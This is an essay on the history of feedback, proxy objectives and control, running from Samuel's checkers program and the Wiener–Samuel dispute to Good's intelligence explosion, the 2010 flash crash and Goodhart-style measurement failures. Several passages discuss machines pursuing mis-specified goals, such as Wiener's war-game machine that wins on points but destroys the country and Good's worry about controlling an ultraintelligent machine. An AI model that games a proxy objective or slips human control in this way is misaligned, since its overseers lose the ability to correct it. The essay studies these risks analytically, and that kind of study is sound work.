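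Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that this safeguard makes useless scores less likely but does not rule them out. If some combination of the adjustable features rose and fell with piece advantage, a weight of −10 on that combination would cancel the fixed term and make every score equal again. They suggest that something similar may have happened when the program got worse during long sessions of self-play. Setting the largest weight to zero may then have helped by breaking up scores that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning. Whether Beta copied Alpha's weights depended on the results of games, but after each move the program adjusted weights mainly by comparing scores with other scores.

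Piece advantage was a proxy objective. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a legal move, and giving up pieces sometimes helps to do so. Samuel used piece advantage because the program could seldom search as far as the end of the game.

Another version of the program, which memorized positions and their scores, had trouble finishing games that it was winning. Samuel wanted the program to win, but its scores rewarded it only for reaching positions from which it could win. With two kings against one, almost every move leads to such a position, so the scores did not distinguish moves that made progress from moves that wasted time. To remedy this, Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move of delay, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

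### Wiener's argument

Wiener had been worrying for ten years by then about machines that follow instructions literally. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, though its editor rejected the drafts. In it he warned that machines would do what people asked, which was not necessarily what people should have asked. He argued this more fully in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May.

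Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. A trick that beats a checkers program with fixed weights once will beat it every time, but a program that adjusts its weights by analyzing past games may stop losing to it. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. However, the designer no longer understood many of the steps in the machine's decisions, or the purpose of its moves.

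People might work this out eventually, but machines act so much faster than people that the explanation might come long after the machine had finished, too late to prevent a disaster. Wiener compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines had to improve in step with the machines' performance.

Reacting quickly does not help people who do not know that anything is wrong. Wiener returned to the example of patients with ataxia, who have lost the sense of where their limbs are and may be unable to stand even though their muscles and motor nerves are healthy. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but lack the information to know they should. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could build up a huge stock of unsaleable bottles and go bankrupt before learning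 that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concludes, in his best-known sentence, that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to get the data they need to intervene in time, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine would probably find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. Ashby's trial-and-error method would not help, because it requires the machine's owners to survive its mistakes.

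### Late figures and wrong figures

Delay and a missing measurement, both familiar problems in control engineering, can each ruin the owner of the bottle factory. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, and reports of unsold stock take 180 days to reach the owner. When the first day's surplus appears in the figures, the warehouse already holds 1.8 million unsold bottles. The unsold stock at that point equals the daily surplus multiplied by the delay, so if the daily surplus is ten times as large, the reports must arrive in a tenth of the time to keep the damage the same. This calculation quantifies Wiener's demand that understanding should keep pace with performance.

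Late reports also limit how strongly the owner can correct the mistake. Suppose the owner adjusts production so that the stock shrinks each month by a fraction *K* of the last reported surplus, and makes extra bottles whenever the report shows a shortage. Nyquist's criterion, applied earlier to the same kind of loop, requires *KT* < 1.57, so with a delay *T* of six months, *K* must stay below about 0.26 a month. If the owner tries to clear a third of the reported surplus every month, the stock will swing between glut and shortage, and the swings will grow.

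Faster reports would not help if they measured the wrong thing. A daily count of bottles produced would show only that the factory was doing what its program required. The owner needs a separate sales figure, just as the people in the cold house needed a second thermometer in the study.

Wiener's warning about the purpose given to a machine applies when people cannot learn the machine's results in time to act on them. Nobody can then correct the target while the machine is running, so any mistake in it directly affects the result. Engineers would call this open-loop control of the target, even though the machine itself may contain many feedback loops. People can tolerate a less accurate statement of what they want if they can see the results and stop the machine before it does much harm.

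Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. Slaveholders, he wrote, wanted slaves to be intelligent as well as obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters, and he expected machines to do the same as they became more capable. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before his master gave any orders, and Wiener did not explain why a machine would. Ashby had shown that whoever sets the target of a perfect regulator controls the outcome, even if the regulator is far more capable than they are. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a master who cannot follow the slave's methods cannot check them, and so depends on having described the task completely. The bottle factory example supports the same claim without assuming that the machine wants anything.

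Wiener ended the article by describing science as a control process so slow that fifty years in it are like a day in a person's life. In this process people are the faster part, but they still get too little information because each scientist sees only a small part of the results. Wiener concluded that using new powers as quickly as possible would not always be better.

### Samuel's reply

The argument appeared at a time of rapid automation. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) reports that the number of general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing rose from seven in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later. Newspapers covered both Wiener's lecture and IBM's reassurances.

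Samuel published a reply to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 and called it a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

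Samuel's refutation is a strong answer to the comparison with slavery. Nothing in the checkers program could make it want to stop playing checkers or escape from Samuel. It learned only better weights for features that he had listed, in a game whose rules he had written down.

Samuel's reply does not answer the claim about unforeseen consequences, because intentions that follow from a programmer's rules may still surprise the programmer. An article reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) argued that writing down a learning machine's program does not enable anyone to predict its behaviour accurately, because the processing is far too complex. Samuel's own experiments support this. He had written the rule for changing the weights of the features, but had to run the program to find out what the weights would become. At the start of one series, he had given many of the features the wrong sign,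 and the program reversed these signs after 13 or 14 games. During another series, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point.

Some of the program's behavior also came from its opponents. When people played badly against it, the program drew false conclusions about which features were valuable, and Samuel had to change the rule to protect it. "Put in" therefore has to cover everything the machine encounters during training. In that broad sense, the principle is true of any deterministic machine, but it no longer implies that the programmer intended the result.

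Samuel's footnote about constant scores raises another difficulty for the reply. A program that counts squares and scores every position the same has followed Samuel's rules and passed the test he set for it, but it is useless for playing checkers. Wiener's examples are of this kind. The war machine wins the war game as its rules define winning, and the factory produces as many bottles as it can. Neither machine needs a will or magic, so Wiener did not have to accept either half of Samuel's choice.

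Wiener and Samuel also meant different things by a genie. Samuel meant a being with supernatural powers and a will of its own. Wiener was more interested in stories where magic carries out a wish exactly as worded. A machine that does only what its programmer specified is much closer to the magic in those stories.

### *God and Golem, Inc.*

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener considered the objection that a machine's designer has built in all of its intelligence. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but said it did not mean the designer had foreseen all the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he could easily have beaten his own program, yet for a while it beat him fairly consistently.

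Samuel's loss to his program is weaker evidence that he had not foreseen how it would play than Wiener supposed. A person can know exactly how a calculator works and still lose to it at long division, and Samuel's program could examine far more positions than he could. Samuel also beat the program after some further instruction in checkers. The program's shifting weights are better evidence that he had not foreseen how it would play.

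In the book's more original argument, Wiener argued that a learning machine could take over any task that has a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, since even a child can tell who has won. At the other extreme is the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the mallets are live flamingos and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to play it well because it has no standard of good play. War and business fall between the two. People can make them into games by choosing a test of success, which the machine then learns to pass. Wiener believed that people were already making nuclear war into such a game to decide policy.

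Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show what can go wrong. A couple wish on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, a representative of their son's employer tells them that their son has died in a factory accident and that the company is offering them £200. The couple would never have agreed to exchange their son's life for the money, but it had not occurred to them to rule that out in their wish.

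Wiener also asked why people would hand such decisions to machines, and partly blamed the wish to escape responsibility. In a firing squad, some of the rifles hold blanks, so each soldier can believe that someone else fired the fatal shot. Wiener thought that an official launching a nuclear attack would take the same comfort from a machine that seemed objective and that nobody fully understood. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger of machines getting the upper hand on "intellectual laziness". Samuel also traced the trouble to people, but he and Wiener disagreed about whether people would notice their mistakes in time.

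### Samuel in 1981

Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed but wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. In a draft of the comments, he went further and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Freethink's article also counts Wiener's warnings among the prophecies that did not come true.

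Twenty years without a disaster was evidence against anyone who expected one soon, but it was weaker evidence about Wiener's argument, which concerned machines that learn their own policies and act too fast for people to intervene. Few of the computers at work in 1981 did both. Most followed instructions that programmers had written in full, and people usually had time to check the results.

Samuel's comments also contain a reason to take the warning more seriously. He explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because Wiener believed computers would always be much simpler than brains and therefore severely limited. Samuel thought this was wrong, since engineers would soon be able to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. If Wiener's calm depended on the limits of the hardware, the new chips were a reason for him to worry more, and Samuel himself supposed that they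 would have made Wiener's obsession worse. Samuel nevertheless held that the conclusion of 1952 was still valid, and that machines threatened people only by embodying human stupidity, as the bottle factory would.

### How AI research left cybernetics

By the time Wiener's article appeared, research on intelligent machines was moving away from cybernetics. John McCarthy had proposed the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later wrote that one reason for the new name was to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him. Another was that he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

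Samuel's 1959 paper shows the technical side of the separation. Samuel wrote that training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment should lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other approach was to build a highly organized program that could learn only certain things. Samuel chose the second because the networks engineers could then build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. Many AI researchers made the same choice. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a simple one-layer network could not perform some basic calculations. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* retells Papert's later fairy-tale version of the history, in which neural networks finally replace AI as the favourite.

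The separation was never complete, since Samuel's program was a feedback loop and he diagnosed its oscillations as a control engineer would. But it meant that researchers who wrote programs in terms of symbols and search had little reason to read Wiener on delay and missing information. AI training is now much closer to the approach Samuel put aside, in which reward alters a large network and nobody lists the features it should use. Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener fits these systems less well because their programmers specify far less of what the machine learns.

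### Did later researchers merely rediscover Wiener?

Wiener's sentence about purpose drew renewed attention as machine learning grew. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a work on AI in education, says its significance had remained "largely obscured to AI practitioners" until then. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to revive it. He and his colleagues opened a technical paper with it in 2016, and he quoted it again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A survey of the field, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), credits Wiener with starting the concern.

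These citations are evidence against the idea that AI safety researchers came upon the problem without knowing of Wiener. They do not show that the researchers got it from him, since an author can have an idea first and find a predecessor later. Other sources were also available. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage. It also lists a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, better known for the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, as an early source for the view that such machines need goals friendly to humans. Wiener was therefore one of several people to give this kind of warning, although his 1949 essay shows that he was among the earliest.

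The word "merely" is harder to defend. Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine but gave no method for becoming sure. He did not measure how much harm a slightly wrong purpose does, and no machine of his day could have provided the evidence. In a 2016 paper, Russell and colleagues dropped his assumption that people put a finished purpose into the machine. Their machine treats what its user wants as unknown and learns about it from what the user does.

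Wiener also wrote as though "we" had a single purpose. Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that most technical work has similarly considered one person and one machine, and argues that researchers also need to consider the values of whole societies. Russell and Andrew Critch's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. A factory owner would not prevent these harms by stating the right purpose for one factory.

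When Gabriel and Ghazavi quote Wiener's sentence, they replace the middle of it with an ellipsis, as Russell and colleagues did in 2016. The missing words describe action so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene. They add practical advice to Wiener's warning about choosing goals: when people cannot be sure of the goal, they should slow the machine down, make its actions reversible, or get better information about what it is doing.

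## 1935–2010: Loops that run away, from arms races to the flash crash

Positive feedback often arises outside machines. If two countries each buy weapons because the other is buying them, every purchase adds to the reason for the next. Researchers studied such loops in the 1930s, before Wiener named cybernetics. By 2010 computers were trading with one another so fast that a similar loop may have helped drive the American stock market down and back up within 36 minutes.

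### Bateson on rivalry

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the word "schismogenesis" in 1935 for a split between two groups that widens because each reacts to the other. His article, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), describes two forms. In the symmetrical form, both groups behave the same way. If each answers boasting with boasting, both boast more, and Bateson expected the rivalry to end in hostility unless something restrained it. In the complementary form, the groups behave in opposite ways. One group's submissiveness encourages the other to be more assertive, which brings more submission. Bateson saw early signs of this in Europe's new dictatorships, where a dictator's associates pushed him into ever greater pride.

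Bateson also looked for things that could restrain these runaway loops. A squire who plays in the village cricket match once a year may get on much better with the villagers, because a little equal rivalry offsets an unequal relationship. Mutual dependence can help too, as when one group supplies sago and the other fish. A common enemy can unite two groups, though it may also start a new rivalry. Bateson thought ordinary two-way trade was a weak restraint because rivalry erodes it, and noted that the nations of Europe were deliberately cutting their trade with one another.

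Leaders might also notice the process and cooperate to stop it, but Bateson thought this unlikely. He expected governments to keep reacting "to each other's reactions rather than pay attention to circumstances". Europe was at war four years later. According to Thomassen's *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes* (2016), the article apparently had little effect, and Bateson returned to the idea in a 1936 book on the Iatmul people of New Guinea.

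Bateson's account explains why a rivalry might grow, but it gives no way to tell which rivalries will run away and which will settle.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on the mathematics of weather, had put a similar idea into equations. He began this work in 1919, but it became widely known only when his book *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960, after his death. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, then

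d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost and fatigue of keeping weapons restrain each country. The last terms, *g* and *h*, represent standing grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

The race can stand still only where both right-hand sides are zero. To find out whether it returns there after a disturbance, let *u* and *v* be the distances of *x* and *y* from that point. The grievances cancel out, leaving

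d*u*/d*t* = *kv* − *au*

d*v*/d*t* = *lu* − *bv*

As with Maxwell's governor, suppose that both distances change in proportion to e^(*nt*). Then (*n* + *a*)*u* = *kv* and (*n* + *b*)*v* = *lu*. Multiplying these together and dividing by *uv* gives (*n* + *a*)(*n* + *b*) = *kl*, or

*n*² + (*a* + *b*)*n* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0

Both roots are real when *k* and *l* are positive, so this race never oscillates. The roots add up to −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If the product is positive, both roots are negative and the disturbance dies away. If it is negative, one root is positive and the disturbance grows. The race therefore settles only if

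*ab* > *kl*

This is a condition on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a change. An extra unit of *y* eventually raises *x* by *k*/*a*, and an extra unit of *x* raises *y* by *l*/*b*, so the gain is *kl*/*ab*. The race settles if the gain is below one, just as a microphone doesn't howl if the sound comes back quieter after each trip.

The table shows *x*, which here equals *y*, when both countries start with no weapons and *a* = *b* = *g* = *h* = 1.

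| Reaction strength | Loop gain | *t* = 5 | *t* = 10 | *t* = 20 | *t* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = *l* = 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| *k* = *l* = 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| *k* = *l* = 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.6 | 32 | 268 | 2,012 |

At 0.8, both sides settle at 5. Without the mutual reaction, each would have stopped at 1, so positive feedback can enlarge a deviation fivefold without running away. At 1.2, both sides grow without limit.

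Because the condition depends on the product *kl*, one country can stop the runaway alone. If *k* stays at 1.2 but the second country lowers *l* to 0.5, the race settles at *x* = 5.5 and *y* = 3.75, leaving the second country with fewer weapons than its rival. A smaller reduction, to *l* = 0.8, also satisfies the condition, but the gain is then 0.96 and the race settles at much higher levels, *x* = 55 and *y* = 45.

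Goodwill can make the outcome depend on the starting point. Suppose *g* and *h* are −1 and both reaction strengths are 1.2. The balance point is again 5, but it is unstable. Two countries that start with 6 units each will arm without limit, while two that start with 4 will disarm completely.

The equations are more useful for reasoning about rivalry than for forecasting it. They treat a country as a single quantity that responds in a fixed way, though its government may change or its economy may collapse. Researchers who applied the model to the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea found little support for it.

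### Maruyama on growth that builds

Runaway growth in an arms race is dangerous because armaments are what is growing. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) argued that the same kind of loop also creates much of the structure in the world, and that cybernetics had neglected it by concentrating on stabilizing systems such as thermostats.

Maruyama's main example is a city on a uniform plain. One farmer happens to settle at a certain spot and others follow. Somebody opens a tool shop, the shop becomes a meeting place, and a food stand opens next to it. The village makes it easier to sell crops, so it attracts more farms, and those farms need more industry. A historian who looks for a geographical reason for the city's location will not find one, because any spot would have done. Similar conditions can therefore lead to very different results, even in a world without chance, if a tiny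 initial difference is amplified.

Species can develop in the same way. Cold-tolerant members of a species may move somewhere colder, where the climate eliminates their less tolerant offspring. The survivors can then move somewhere colder still. Similarly, better camouflage in moths favours predators with sharper eyesight, which in turn favour better-camouflaged moths. In this arms race, both sides become more capable but not necessarily safer.

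Maruyama told the two kinds of loop apart by counting the influences in which a rise in one quantity lowers the next. A loop with an odd number of these influences counteracts a change, and a loop with an even number amplifies it. In one counteracting loop, more people in a city produce more garbage, which breeds bacteria and disease, which reduce the population. In an amplifying loop, more people bring modernization and better sanitation, which reduces bacteria and therefore disease, so the population grows. Ashby's ring of magnets followed this rule, running away when it had two reversed connections and settling when it had three.

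The rule gives the direction of the feedback but not its strength. Richardson's race has no negative influences between the two countries, so Maruyama would call it amplifying, yet at 0.8 it settles. Maruyama did recognize that a system's behaviour depends on the strength of each loop. The paper wrongly claims that growing cities and organisms go against the second law of thermodynamics. That law concerns isolated systems, and both take in energy from outside.

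### What ends a runaway

No real quantity grows forever, so the gain of a runaway loop must eventually fall to one or below. Often the loop uses up the resources it depends on. In other cases a counteracting loop grows along with it. In Maruyama's example, investment produces capital and therefore more investment, until income tax takes enough of the profit to stabilize the total. One growing city can also prevent another from growing nearby.

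Such limits may stop the growth far from any level people would have chosen. Suppose each country in Richardson's race at 1.2 can afford a reaction of at most 12 units. Growth looks unlimited until both sides have 10 units of weapons. The ceiling then takes effect, and they settle at 13. An observer could not have predicted that level from the earlier growth.

A runaway loop can also end when it destroys one of its parts, as Bateson expected of unrestrained rivalry, or when somebody interrupts it. To interrupt it, somebody must notice the runaway and be able to act before it does its damage. Wiener had warned that people might fail at this when machines act faster than they do.

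### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, applied the idea of runaway to machines that design machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

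The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

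Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. Good was recommending the project, and the proviso states the condition under which it would be safe.

Good's premises establish that the feedback is positive, but "explosion" also requires an assumption about its gain. Suppose that the first machine-designed improvement is worth one unit and that each later improvement is *r* times the one before. The total is

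1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is 0.8, every machine is better than its predecessor, as Good says, but the total never exceeds 5. If *r* is 1.2, the total passes 180 after 20 generations and has no limit. Good tacitly assumed that each improvement would help enough with the next to keep *r* from staying below one. That might be false if the easiest improvements come first, or if progress depends on experiments and equipment that cleverness alone cannot speed up.

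The time each improvement takes also matters. Suppose that every improvement is equally large and the first takes a year. If each takes half as long as the last, any number of them can in theory fit into two years, but if each takes twice as long, the tenth is complete only after 1,023 years. Researchers are now measuring how much AI speeds up AI research to try to find out which case is closer to the truth.

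Good's conclusion is still worrying despite this gap, because the first ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, already far surpass everyone. People could lose control of it even if later improvements soon tailed off. The problem of control therefore does not depend on the gain assumption, which Good needed only for the explosion.

Good (1962) had noticed that the loop might also break because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

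Under Good's proviso, people who do not know how to control the machine must ask it, and they can safely follow its answer only if it is already honest and willing to be controlled. Reading a thermostat again does not show whether it is in the wrong place. People would likewise need some independent way to check the machine's advice, which the proviso does not provide.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

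In the stock market, runaway had already become too fast for people to interrupt by hand. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the main official account of the flash crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their findings to 30 September 2010. The regulators used early analysis by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, whose paper *The Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the account at length.

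The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day amid bad news from Europe, and buyers were holding back. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. News reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

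The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. This was meant to keep its sales in proportion to what the market could absorb. Trading volume served as a proxy for liquidity, the ability to trade large amounts without moving the price much, because a busy market is usually a liquid one.

The proxy failed that afternoon. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any time. They had accumulated about 3,300 contracts before they "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With few other buyers, these firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the report compared to a game of hot potato. Every resale counted as volume, so the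 program sold faster even though no new buyers had arrived.

A simple calculation shows when this loop could run away. Suppose that other business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in the following minute, including the first sale. Then

next minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × *m* × this minute's volume

The loop gain is 0.09*m*. If nobody resells, *m* is 1 and volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute. If *m* is 5, it settles at about 18,000, and if *m* is 10, it settles at 100,000, with the program selling 9,000 of them. Volume grows without limit only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. That figure does not show how much of the increase came from resale,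 because many investors were also selling for their own reasons.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the exchange's books, less than 1% of the amount that morning. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) shows that nearly all of this fall came in the last three and a half minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of large companies, lost about 1,000 points.

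### The five-second pause

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built it to interrupt a different loop. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Those sales can lower the price enough to set off more stop orders. The safeguard triggers when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause traders can place, change or cancel orders, but none are filled. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction.

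Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and then rose 6.4% by 3:08, which brought the E-mini almost back to where it had started. The five-second pause gave trading programs enough time to send new buy orders, though it gave people very little time to understand what had gone wrong.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Within weeks the SEC chairman told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks.

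### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied responsibility before the final report came out. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract during the sell-off, and that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said the company made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The company sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

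The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because total volume includes contracts that fast traders sold and bought back. The price depends on how much somebody has to buy and keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva list earlier market falls that involved very large sellers, including one in January 2008 while the bank Société Générale was selling a rogue trader's positions.

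A better objection is that the program sold faster while prices were recovering. CME Group says the whole sale took about 20 minutes, so the program sold its last 40,000 contracts in roughly seven minutes, about twice as fast as before. Faster selling by the program therefore cannot explain the fall by itself, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered at least as much. In the minutes around the bottom, investors who were reducing their holdings sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, several times the program's average rate.

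Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders also rejected the hot-potato explanation. The market-data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that demanded an immediate sale. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that about half of its orders did.

The fast traders' role in the crash is harder to determine. On the three days before it, they tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell, while slower market makers did the opposite. In control terms, the first pattern resembles positive feedback and the second negative feedback, although the figures do not show whether the trades caused the price changes or responded to them. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The later journal version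 emphasizes that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. An unchanged pattern could still have worsened the crash, because a trading rule that is harmless in a calm market can add to a runaway in a thin one.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* suggests another mechanism. Traders normally keep prices equal across exchanges by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If they stop, a seller on one exchange can reach only the buyers there. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices stopped matching shortly before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. A large sale could still have triggered the crash, since this mechanism would explain why so few buyers responded.

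In 2015 the American government named a new suspect in the crash, the London trader Navinder Sarao. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, describes the charge of "spoofing", or placing orders to mislead others with no intention of trading. Sarao later pleaded guilty, but Aldrich and colleagues had found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because they were mostly far from the current price and imbalances among such orders had almost no effect on later prices. Aldrich and colleagues considered the regulators' explanation consistent with the data and produced a similar crash in a simulation.

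Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause had ended the crash. As prices fell, one of the market's data feeds reported some trades later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they knew which ones were old. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the labels appeared shortly after the pause.

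## 1956–2026: Why measures fail when they become targets

The selling program in the flash crash treated trading volume as a sign of liquidity, although its own sales raised the volume. Offices, police forces and central banks had similar trouble with their measures long before. Writers in several fields described such problems between 1956 and 1976, but they did not all describe the same fault.

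### Quotas, crime figures and rewards

V. F. Ridgway, a management scholar, collected early examples of measures failing as targets in a 1956 article on performance measurement. Managers at a public employment office judged interviewers by how many interviews they held, so the interviewers hurried through them and spent little time finding people jobs. Investigators at a law-enforcement agency had a monthly quota of cases, and towards the end of the month they chose quick ones regardless of which others were waiting.

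Ridgway doubted that more measures would solve the problem. With several measures, employees have to guess how much of one is worth giving up for another. A combined score removes the guesswork but puts employees under constant pressure to raise the score. Even figures that managers collect only for information can have this effect, because employees take them as a sign of what matters in the job.

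The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the indicator will also distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Police who record serious thefts as minor ones make the crime figures less accurate, but their policing may be no worse than before. In Texarkana, a school contractor whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers to particular questions, which made the scores less reliable and the teaching worse.

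Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" describes failures that require no cheating. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, but those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour, so staying alive until then served them better than taking risks to win. Universities similarly hope for good teaching but promote people for research. In such cases the reward may have been a poor measure of the true objective from the start.

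### The equation for British money

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when a relationship that had looked reliable stopped working. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and many hoped to do so by controlling the amount of money in the economy. They therefore needed to know how much money people and companies would choose to hold. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank study of 1974, used equations of this form:

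log of money wanted = constant + *a* × log of real income + log of prices − *c* × log(1 + interest rate on other assets)

Each quarter, actual money holdings then moved a fixed share of the way toward the desired amount, just as the room heater closed a fixed share of its gap each minute. For M3, a broad total that included interest-bearing deposits, the share was 36%, so about 83% of any gap would be gone in a year.

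Hacche fitted the equations to figures from 1963 to 1971 and tested them on the next ten quarters. The forecasts for M3 were too low in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice its usual size. The forecasts for M1, a narrower total without those deposits, had only two errors that large. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. When Hacche refitted the M3 equation with data up to the end of 1972, it implied a runaway, with the gap growing by 1.3% each quarter. Hacche rejected this as implausible and looked for something the equation had left out.

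The likely cause was a banking reform of September 1971. Until then, the main banks had agreed to pay a standard rate on deposits, 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's rate, and the government had limited their lending. The reform ended both. Banks began to compete for large deposits, and companies moved money into these deposits. At times a company could borrow from one bank at 9%, say, and deposit the money at another at 10%. On £1 million it would earn £10,000 a year and add £1 million to M3 without planning to buy anything.

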